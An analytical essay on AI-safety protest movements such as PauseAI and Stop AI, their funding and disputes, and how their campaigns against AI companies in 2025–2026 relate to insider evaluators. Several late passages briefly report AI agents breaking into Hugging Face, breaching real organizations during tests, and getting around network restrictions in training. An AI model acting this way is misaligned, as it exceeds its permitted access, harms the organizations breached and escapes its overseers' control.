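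The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program backed by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, has supported protest only briefly. In 2024 it gave PauseAI US several advance grants but nothing in the main round, which left the group with money only until the end of the year. According to a secondhand account from people in the field, PauseAI was later turned down because the fund had ruled out advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke told by a fictional character. The fund may describe its reasons differently.

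Some money comes from supporters instead. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* advertised €21,000 in matched donations. Money from members who had never given to AI safety is what Jaag calls lift, or new giving, while an appeal to established donors may mostly shift money from other safety groups. Da Rui and Fournes list this shift among the ways PauseAI could do harm. They propose checking whether PauseAI's money comes from the same pool as other valuable work, though they admit the effect is hard to observe.

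### Why PauseAI disowned PauseAI US

PauseAI once described PauseAI US as one of the national organizations in its network. By June 2026 da Rui and Maxime Fournes were calling it a separate organization with a different approach. Later that year Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, emailed supporters that PauseAI no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. He invited American supporters to keep working with PauseAI.

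The dispute was over personal criticism. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore said that nobody could work at Anthropic and be serious about safety, and called a researcher who had joined it a sellout. She has also argued that AI developers should face Nuremberg-style trials. In its email, PauseAI accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on character as incompatible with nonviolence, and argued that shaming people would not build a broad movement. PauseAI also hoped to win over the AI safety community, which includes many of the people Elmore criticizes.

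Elmore has not apologized for the quarrel. Her essay on it, whose title comes from the feuding factions in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, rejects the idea that the groups should simply get along. According to her critics' summary, she argues that the situation is an emergency, that companies and their staff can easily ignore polite criticism, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step toward changing someone's mind. She also says that naming people brings in donations and recruits. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US who has often challenged her, credits her with moving the Overton window.

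Some people who agreed that PauseAI should cut its ties rejected its reason. They pointed out that people need to judge character to decide, for example, whether a chief executive will keep a promise. One proposal was for organizations to report what companies have done and leave moral verdicts to individuals. Another objection to Elmore's approach was that it could discourage cooperation between insiders and protesters. A safety researcher inside a company could write a paper that PauseAI shows to lawmakers, but would be less willing to help people who want to prosecute her.

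The shared name made the dispute worse. Unlike the separate groups in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, PauseAI and PauseAI US were easy to confuse, and people who saw Elmore's posts often assumed she spoke for PauseAI everywhere. One said this had put them off joining PauseAI UK, and another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what the American group did. These anecdotes are examples of a radical group hurting a more moderate one by association. PauseAI can withdraw its name from a chapter that breaks its rules, but PauseAI US was legally independent, so the remaining options were to disown it or choose a new name.

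Suppose a public attack on a researcher brings PauseAI US 10 in donations and costs PauseAI 15. In Jaag's notation, L + S = 10 and L − S = −15, so the lift L is −2.5 and the shift S is 12.5. The movement loses 5 overall, but a group that considers only its own donations still makes the attack. Two groups with the same demand can therefore have a serious conflict of interest if they share a reputation and raise money separately.

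Elmore makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she says that his public behavior alienates people, damages the cause, and makes her own public work harder. She and PauseAI both think one activist's conduct affects the others, but they blame different people.

PauseAI also had reason to worry about being associated with violent people, since a group that refuses to work with them may not know in advance who they are. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026) reports that both groups faced questions. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI US had distanced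 itself from Stop AI, saying it had never worked with the group. But Transformer reports that PauseAI co-organized a protest in 2024 with a man whom Stop AI accused in November 2025 of threatening AI companies.

### The argument for access

Insiders argue that access lets them learn what the companies' systems do. Access also pushes them to be accurate, because company staff will notice errors that a crowd would not. Staff who share the insiders' concerns may tell them things in confidence and carry proposals to colleagues. Protesters who treat everyone at the company as an enemy lose much of the benefit of these relationships. Even some PauseAI volunteers say they struggle to have real conversations with people at the leading companies, and see this as a drawback of protesting.

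This need for trust makes insider organizations careful about whom they employ. The Center for AI Safety, which organized a 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed, hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement in 2025. It soon parted ways with him after people found that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the danger. Insiders can also point out that a company is more likely to believe bad news from an evaluator that also reports good news.

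The best reply is that the company controls the access and can ignore the findings. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its safety rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Insiders had helped develop such policies but had no way to make a company keep them. Employees are also limited in what they can say. Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that interviews about extinction risk come mostly from former employees because the companies discourage current ones from talking. Outside evaluators may have more freedom.

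Supporters of protest also cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits. The bill's backers thought it modest, but most of the leading AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it. Protesters conclude that modest demands did not win the industry's consent. Moderates can reasonably reply that California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the next year. Reformers can count that as progress, but it may seem far too slow to people who expect a catastrophe within a few years.

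### The argument for protest

PauseAI's case starts with a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group's organizers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that expert briefings fail because too few voters care. Bricmont's remark is weak evidence by itself, since an unconvinced politician could have said the same thing to be polite. The idea that politicians need public pressure to act resembles the bidding game, in which a request is more likely to succeed when refusing it has consequences.

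Protest may also make it safer to agree in public. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who copy each other because a manager who loses money alone is ruined, while one who loses it along with everyone else keeps his clients. A politician who warns about AI alone runs a similar risk. If many ordinary people are visibly worried, the warning becomes safe to give, even if nobody has produced a better argument for it.

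Critics reply that the public is not ready. According to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, the group copies the climate movement but lacks the scientific consensus that supports that movement, and blockading an AI office would make its members look like caricatures of doomsayers. The criticism of blockades applies to Stop AI rather than PauseAI, whose leaders refused to allow them. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of an activist training conference, describes lobbying practice and an emphasis on nonviolence. The participant found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected. PauseAI's methods may therefore be milder than its reputation suggests, which is a problem because the group depends on its reputation.

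A larger movement might also drift from its original goal. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Da Rui and Fournes want to keep chapters on message through a charter and a license to use the name, which can govern what a chapter publishes but can't make its members care about extinction.

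Recent events in Washington support parts of both arguments. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. By his account, about six members of Congress came to a meeting planned with one after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. MIRI wants something close to what PauseAI wants but works through books and briefings, so a radical demand does not by itself prevent a group from meeting with lawmakers. Lawmakers came to Soares without an organized movement of the kind da Rui and Fournes say is necessary. But public concern about AI also rose sharply that week, and the lawmakers may have been responding to it.

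### Which assumptions of the bargaining models hold

In the privacy game, two firms compete for one partner. AI evaluators are usually in a weaker position than that partner. They can test models from several companies, so a company does not lose its chance when a rival signs up, and the company decides whom to let in. Suppose an evaluation is worth 20 to a company and would protect it from protests that cost it 30. An evaluator with no competitors and a credible threat to walk away could ask for reforms costing up to 50. But if two similar evaluators would each rather settle for 10 than lose access, the company can play them off against each other until one accepts 10, even if the protests become more damaging. The example exaggerates the evaluators' weakness, because METR and Apollo Research do somewhat different tests and a company may want both.

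An evaluator can also offer a company little protection from protest. PauseAI and PauseAI US want a treaty, which no company can grant, and neither would stop protesting against a company because it gave METR access. Working with safety experts may even attract criticism, since Elmore singles out Anthropic partly because it claims to take safety seriously. In the extended bidding game, the probability that the partnership shields the company is near zero, and the winning bid falls to little more than the value of the endorsement. An evaluator could offer more protection if the protesters' demands were narrower. When PauseAI demonstrated at Google DeepMind in 2025 over broken safety commitments, for example, the company could have answered the complaint by letting outsiders test its models.

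Because the shield is so weak, an evaluator has no reason of its own to fund protest, and it would risk losing its access if the company found out. ControlAI depends on lawmakers rather than the companies, so it is freer to work with PauseAI, although the two compete for donors. The most likely funder of both kinds of work is a donor who cares about their combined effect. Such a donor would also have to accept some responsibility for what protesters say and do, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have wanted to avoid.

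Dependence on a company weakens an evaluator's demands only if the evaluator would lose enough by speaking out. Suppose an evaluator values publishing an awkward finding at 10 and continued access at 40. If there is a 30 percent chance that the company will end the arrangement in response, the expected loss is 12 and the evaluator keeps quiet. Public pressure could lower that chance, because a company that dismisses its evaluator during a scandal looks as if it has something to hide. If the chance falls to 20 percent, the expected loss is 8 and the evaluator publishes. Protesters might then help insiders to be candid even without winning them larger concessions. But if protesters treat every honest finding as proof of guilt, they might have the opposite effect, since the company would have more reason to keep evaluators out.

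## Protests against AI companies in 2025 and 2026 and what followed

At most protests against AI companies, activists have asked for far more than a company would concede alone. In its campaign over Google DeepMind's safety reports, PauseAI asked only that the company keep a promise, and this campaign has come closest to winning something.

### Google DeepMind's missing safety report

In 2024 Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish risk assessments of their models and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had helped test them. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model.

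PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London headquarters on June 30. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a few dozen people came. The group demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with dates (PauseAI, 2025). PauseAI's British members then emailed their MPs, as *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* describes, and on August 29 the group published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians with the same three requests.

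The order of events limits what the campaign can have achieved. This chronology comes mainly from *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and from TIME.

| Date | Pressure on Google | Google's actions |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro with no model card |
| April 9 | Press criticism of the missing card | |
| April 16 | | Publishes a short card with a brief section on safety |
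| April 28 | | Expands it to 17 pages and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | | Appears to publish the longer report it had promised in May |
| June 30 | PauseAI's protest | |
| August 29 | The parliamentarians' letter | Names three outside testers and discloses when the UK's AI Security Institute got the model |
| A few months later | | Gives the institute Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it |

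Google published the first model card and its expansion two months before the protest, so criticism from journalists and AI experts is a more likely cause than the protest. Within about two weeks of the release, Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to be breaking a pledge it made at the White House in 2023. Google said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow, but by then it had already offered the model to all its free users.

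The letter got a fuller answer than the protest. Google had earlier declined to say whether any government had tested the model. After the letter, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and with Apollo Research and two other outside testers. It said the institute had received the model only after its release. This partly met the third demand, but Google gave no timetable and no new definition of deployment. A few dozen protesters had made the same request before the 60 parliamentarians did, and the parliamentarians' standing probably explains the fuller answer. PauseAI had recruited them, so a group with a radical ultimate goal also played the role of a moderate one.

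Google defended itself by pointing to its outside testers. One of them, Apollo Research, had no part in the campaign, but the criticism made its testing more useful to Google. This is a small example of a threat externality, although nothing indicates that Apollo got better terms as a result.

PauseAI UK believes its letter was at least part of the reason the institute got Gemini 3 Pro early. The timing fits, but Google was already working with the institute, and the rushed release in March may have been an exception to its usual practice. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby. xAI and OpenAI had similar lapses, as xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 and OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1. Because PauseAI chose Google for its location, not its conduct, these companies offer a rough comparison. If Google's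 reporting improved more than theirs after August 2025, that would be fair evidence that the campaign worked.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had left the group the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He asked the company to stop racing toward general intelligence. The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) writes that the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi started his own strike outside DeepMind in London days later. Denys Sheremet, who also fasted there, asked the major companies to pause work on their most advanced models, according to Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind*. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical advice and Reichstadter after 30 days, without a response from either company.

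The size of the demand explains much of the companies' silence. Suppose halting AI development would cost a company 95% of its profit. By Baron and Diermeier's inequality, a hunger strike would fail whether the damage to the company's reputation was worth 5% or 50% of that profit.

Trazzi had been to a brief PauseAI protest and thought it too easy to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he argues that "you pressure them by getting some immediate attention" and by coming back every day. The strikes got attention, including coverage in Business Insider and The Verge. Attention can help other groups even if the people who attract it win nothing. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue. More moderate groups working on insulation then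 made progress.

A moderate group can benefit in this way only if it has a narrower request ready. At DeepMind, that request was in the parliamentarians' letter, which PauseAI had published about a week before the strike there began. The strike is therefore another possible reason the AI Security Institute got Gemini 3 Pro early, but the letter and the strike came too close together to separate their effects.

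The strike also led to more organizing. Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which by November 2026 was announcing rallies in about 20 cities worldwide.

### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI has given the attendance at its largest London protest, on February 28, 2026, as both 300 and about 500. PauseAI (2026) said in a press release that more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Transformer's report estimates 300 at the peak, and says the co-organizer Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterward to discuss AI. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by a participant, also estimates 300, with an 80 percent chance that the number was between 200 and 500. The better figure for the march is therefore 300.

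The marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. A company can grant this by itself, unlike a treaty, and gives up little if every rival does the same. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle, so the demand was in effect addressed to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither made such a statement that spring.

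The turnout at the joint protest by PauseAI and Pull the Plug overstates support for a pause in AI development. Pull the Plug, which a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had set up a few months earlier, campaigns against the technology's present harms and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The two groups brought roughly equal numbers. Many of the people Transformer interviewed were worried about artists' livelihoods or the water that data centers use. The coalition drew a larger crowd than PauseAI had ever gathered alone, but a company would have had trouble working out what concessions would satisfy that crowd.

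Four days before the march, an Anthropic safety policy that weakened the company's pledge to pause took effect. The company's reasoning resembled the marchers' view that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to its rivals. For that reason, the marchers were asking all the chief executives to support a joint pause.

The reversal also shows a gap in the bargaining models, which assume that a firm keeps any concession it makes. A company has reason to honor a voluntary pledge only while dropping it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Activist groups usually campaign for new promises, and they may have no campaign ready when a company withdraws an old one.

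OpenAI made a limited concession on a narrower issue soon after the march. It had replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the American military's classified systems, and people feared that the military would use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a protest against the company in early March, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that OpenAI was back in talks with the Pentagon to add safeguards to the contract, because an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. The protest was part of a much wider backlash, and the public could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which had been in its own dispute with the Pentagon. The case does fit the models in one respect, since OpenAI could change a contract's terms without giving up its business.

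### Threats against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place because of an alleged threat from Stop AI's other co-founder. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people," but Morgan reports that a member of Stop AI called the police out of caution and that members said they knew of no specific threat. Morgan also reports that the man had struck the group's new leader, Matthew Hall, for refusing him access to its money, and that Hall heard him say that nonviolence was over for him. He later apologized, but Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared, missed a court date and was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

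Stop AI reported its founder, reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence and changed how it worked. It had already begun to talk less about extinction and more about jobs, surveillance and weapons. It held its last public event of 2025, a vigil, at San Francisco City Hall instead of an AI company's office. PauseAI said it had no affiliation with the founder or Stop AI.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, had warned in September that a popular movement would put reputable safety organizations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters." British politicians did not shun PauseAI after the alleged threats. In December MPs held a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organize. This is only a weak test of Leicht's warning, because the alleged threats concerned another group in another country.

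On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. When Goldman described the case five days later, no court had tried these allegations. PauseAI and Stop AI both said that the suspect had never been a member, but neither disputed that he had used its public forum. In December 2025, he wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. The rule kept him out of the group, but it also meant that nobody there would have seen what he wrote next.

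The attack immediately damaged the lawful groups by association. When Holly Elmore of PauseAI US landed in Washington, where she was preparing a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, she faced questions about a man she had never heard of. She told Goldman that the press was smearing her group by connecting it to the crime. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that some members worried about becoming too closely associated with it.

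Commentators disagreed about whether the groups bore any responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He pointed out that the Luddites turned to violence after their grievances were ignored. Sizemore similarly argued that nonviolent organizing gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Protest groups could plausibly push some people toward violence and draw others away from it, and one attacker's case is not enough to show which effect is larger.

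Lawmakers stayed in contact with activists after the attack. Within days, volunteers from PauseAI US demonstrated at the Capitol and attended meetings with congressional staff that the group had arranged for about sixty people. One participant thought the staff asked good questions but acknowledged that politeness is part of their job. The meetings had been scheduled before the attack, so they are weaker evidence of continued willingness to engage than new invitations would be. In September, as described earlier, several members of Congress came to a meeting that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had planned with only one member.

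The effect on funders is harder to judge. PauseAI UK ran short of money that spring because PauseAI had decided that national chapters should raise their own funds. The UK group's appeal brought in little, which could be because donors were wary or because the group was small and had never had to ask before. The Future of Life Institute, which Goldman names as PauseAI's largest single funder, also campaigns for a pause, so it had more reason than most foundations to keep supporting the group.

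Companies also did not stop dealing with insider organizations. METR still investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer. The public sees little in common between METR and the suspect, so METR was less at risk than groups with similar names and a shared subject, such as PauseAI US and Stop AI. By September PauseAI UK was gaining supporters quickly, and *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in recent days. A surge of that size would have hidden the loss even if the group had lost a fifth of its potential recruits because of the attack. The evidence therefore rules out a collapse of the moderate groups but not a smaller negative flank effect.

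### Whether the companies bought protection in September

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

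At first sight, this seems to fit the bidding model. Protest groups had demanded a halt, and the companies offered a much smaller reform to organizations that wanted access. METR, or a group like it, would gain something it had not protested for.

But OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer, whereas a firm bidding for a scarce partner would try to beat it. The episode is more like the one at Citigroup, whose chief executive offered to urge rival banks to follow. Amodei's essay also called openly for coordination.

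The commitments also did not stop the protests. In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). About 150 people gathered there in November, according to *«Stop The AI Race»*, the Greek outlet Enikos' version of an Agence France-Presse report. Anthropic had made its commitment first, but around a hundred people protested outside its offices on November 19, the day it sold shares to the public, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026).

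Four days later a man using the name Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI and to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He meant to protest against OpenAI afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

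If Anthropic was as likely to face protests after its commitment as before, the commitment did not protect it from them, and the company gained only the endorsement. It could hardly have expected fewer protests, because the protesters wanted something else. If it was seeking protection, it was probably from someone other than the protest groups.

As announced, the commitments were also closer to self-regulation than to an engagement, because Anthropic made its promise unilaterally, as it had its pause pledge. An evaluator with a signed agreement and a desk in the building would be harder to dismiss quietly and could threaten a public exit, as Fred Krupp of the EDF threatened to withhold his endorsement from McDonald's.

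### Incidents, investigators and staff

The summer's security incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's September commitments better than the protests do. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on the weekend of July 11. That same weekend, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face, though the public did not yet know it. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Protests had grown for more than a year before these incidents without any company making a similar commitment, but both companies made theirs within two months of the disclosures.

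The incidents also made the protests larger. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* connects a later march to the incidents, and Miller told Foot that everything had changed within a week. The growth of protest and the companies' behavior that autumn would therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other. The Downing Street demonstration that Foot covered took place three days after Amodei's essay, so it cannot have prompted the essay.

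The closest thing to the pause protesters wanted also came from an incident, not a campaign. In September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training run, and the company stopped that run. It then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported.

In the week before the essay, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the AI companies, but President Trump rejected new restrictions on AI. A company that expects an investigation or a law from a future Congress has a reason to let outsiders in first, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to investors who would want reassurance. If that was the motive, voluntary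 deals may, as Lyon warned, weaken the political will for regulation that binds everyone. PauseAI would then have lost ground on a treaty because of a reform that looks like a success.

The companies' own staff may have mattered as much as the protesters. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Amodei's title echoes it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters went to Downing Street after another Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor, so their disapproval hurts an AI company more than that of a hundred protesters. Embedded evaluators would also appeal to staff who worry about safety, which makes an evaluator's endorsement valuable even without a threat from protesters.

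Protest could still have contributed by making the incidents more embarrassing or by making staff feel less alone in speaking out. Suppose, for illustration, that the incidents and the pressure from staff and officials alone gave the commitments a 60 percent chance, and that years of protest raised it to 75 percent. The protests would then deserve the credit in one out of five cases where the commitments were made. A funder could reasonably pay for a contribution of that size, but it would be too small to identify from a single pair of announcements.

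### Protesters turn toward governments

By the end of 2026, many of the protests at company offices included demands that only governments could meet. Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that the protesters at Anthropic on the day of the share sale called mainly for strict regulation and human control over AI. Protesters outside OpenAI earlier that month asked the American and Chinese leaders, who were about to meet, to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. One of them, a former software engineer, told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States did, China would. In London, protesters marched past company offices in February, but on November 21 hundreds of people marched to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

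This is a move from private politics back to public politics, and it changes how protesters can help insider organizations. A threat to a company's reputation might have helped an evaluator get access. A threat of legislation could also help, but only if the company believes that cooperating will soften the law, and protesters who want a strict law have a strong reason to prevent it from being softened.

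The London groups also began to march separately. PauseAI UK organized the November march alone, and Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* advertised another for December 5, starting near where PauseAI's marchers had gathered. The invitation mentioned copyright, data centers, misinformation and surveillance, but not extinction. Separate marches can attract people who would never march together, as Aldashev and colleagues expect of appeals from dissimilar groups. But people who marched in February over both sets of concerns would have to give up two Saturdays within a fortnight to attend both.
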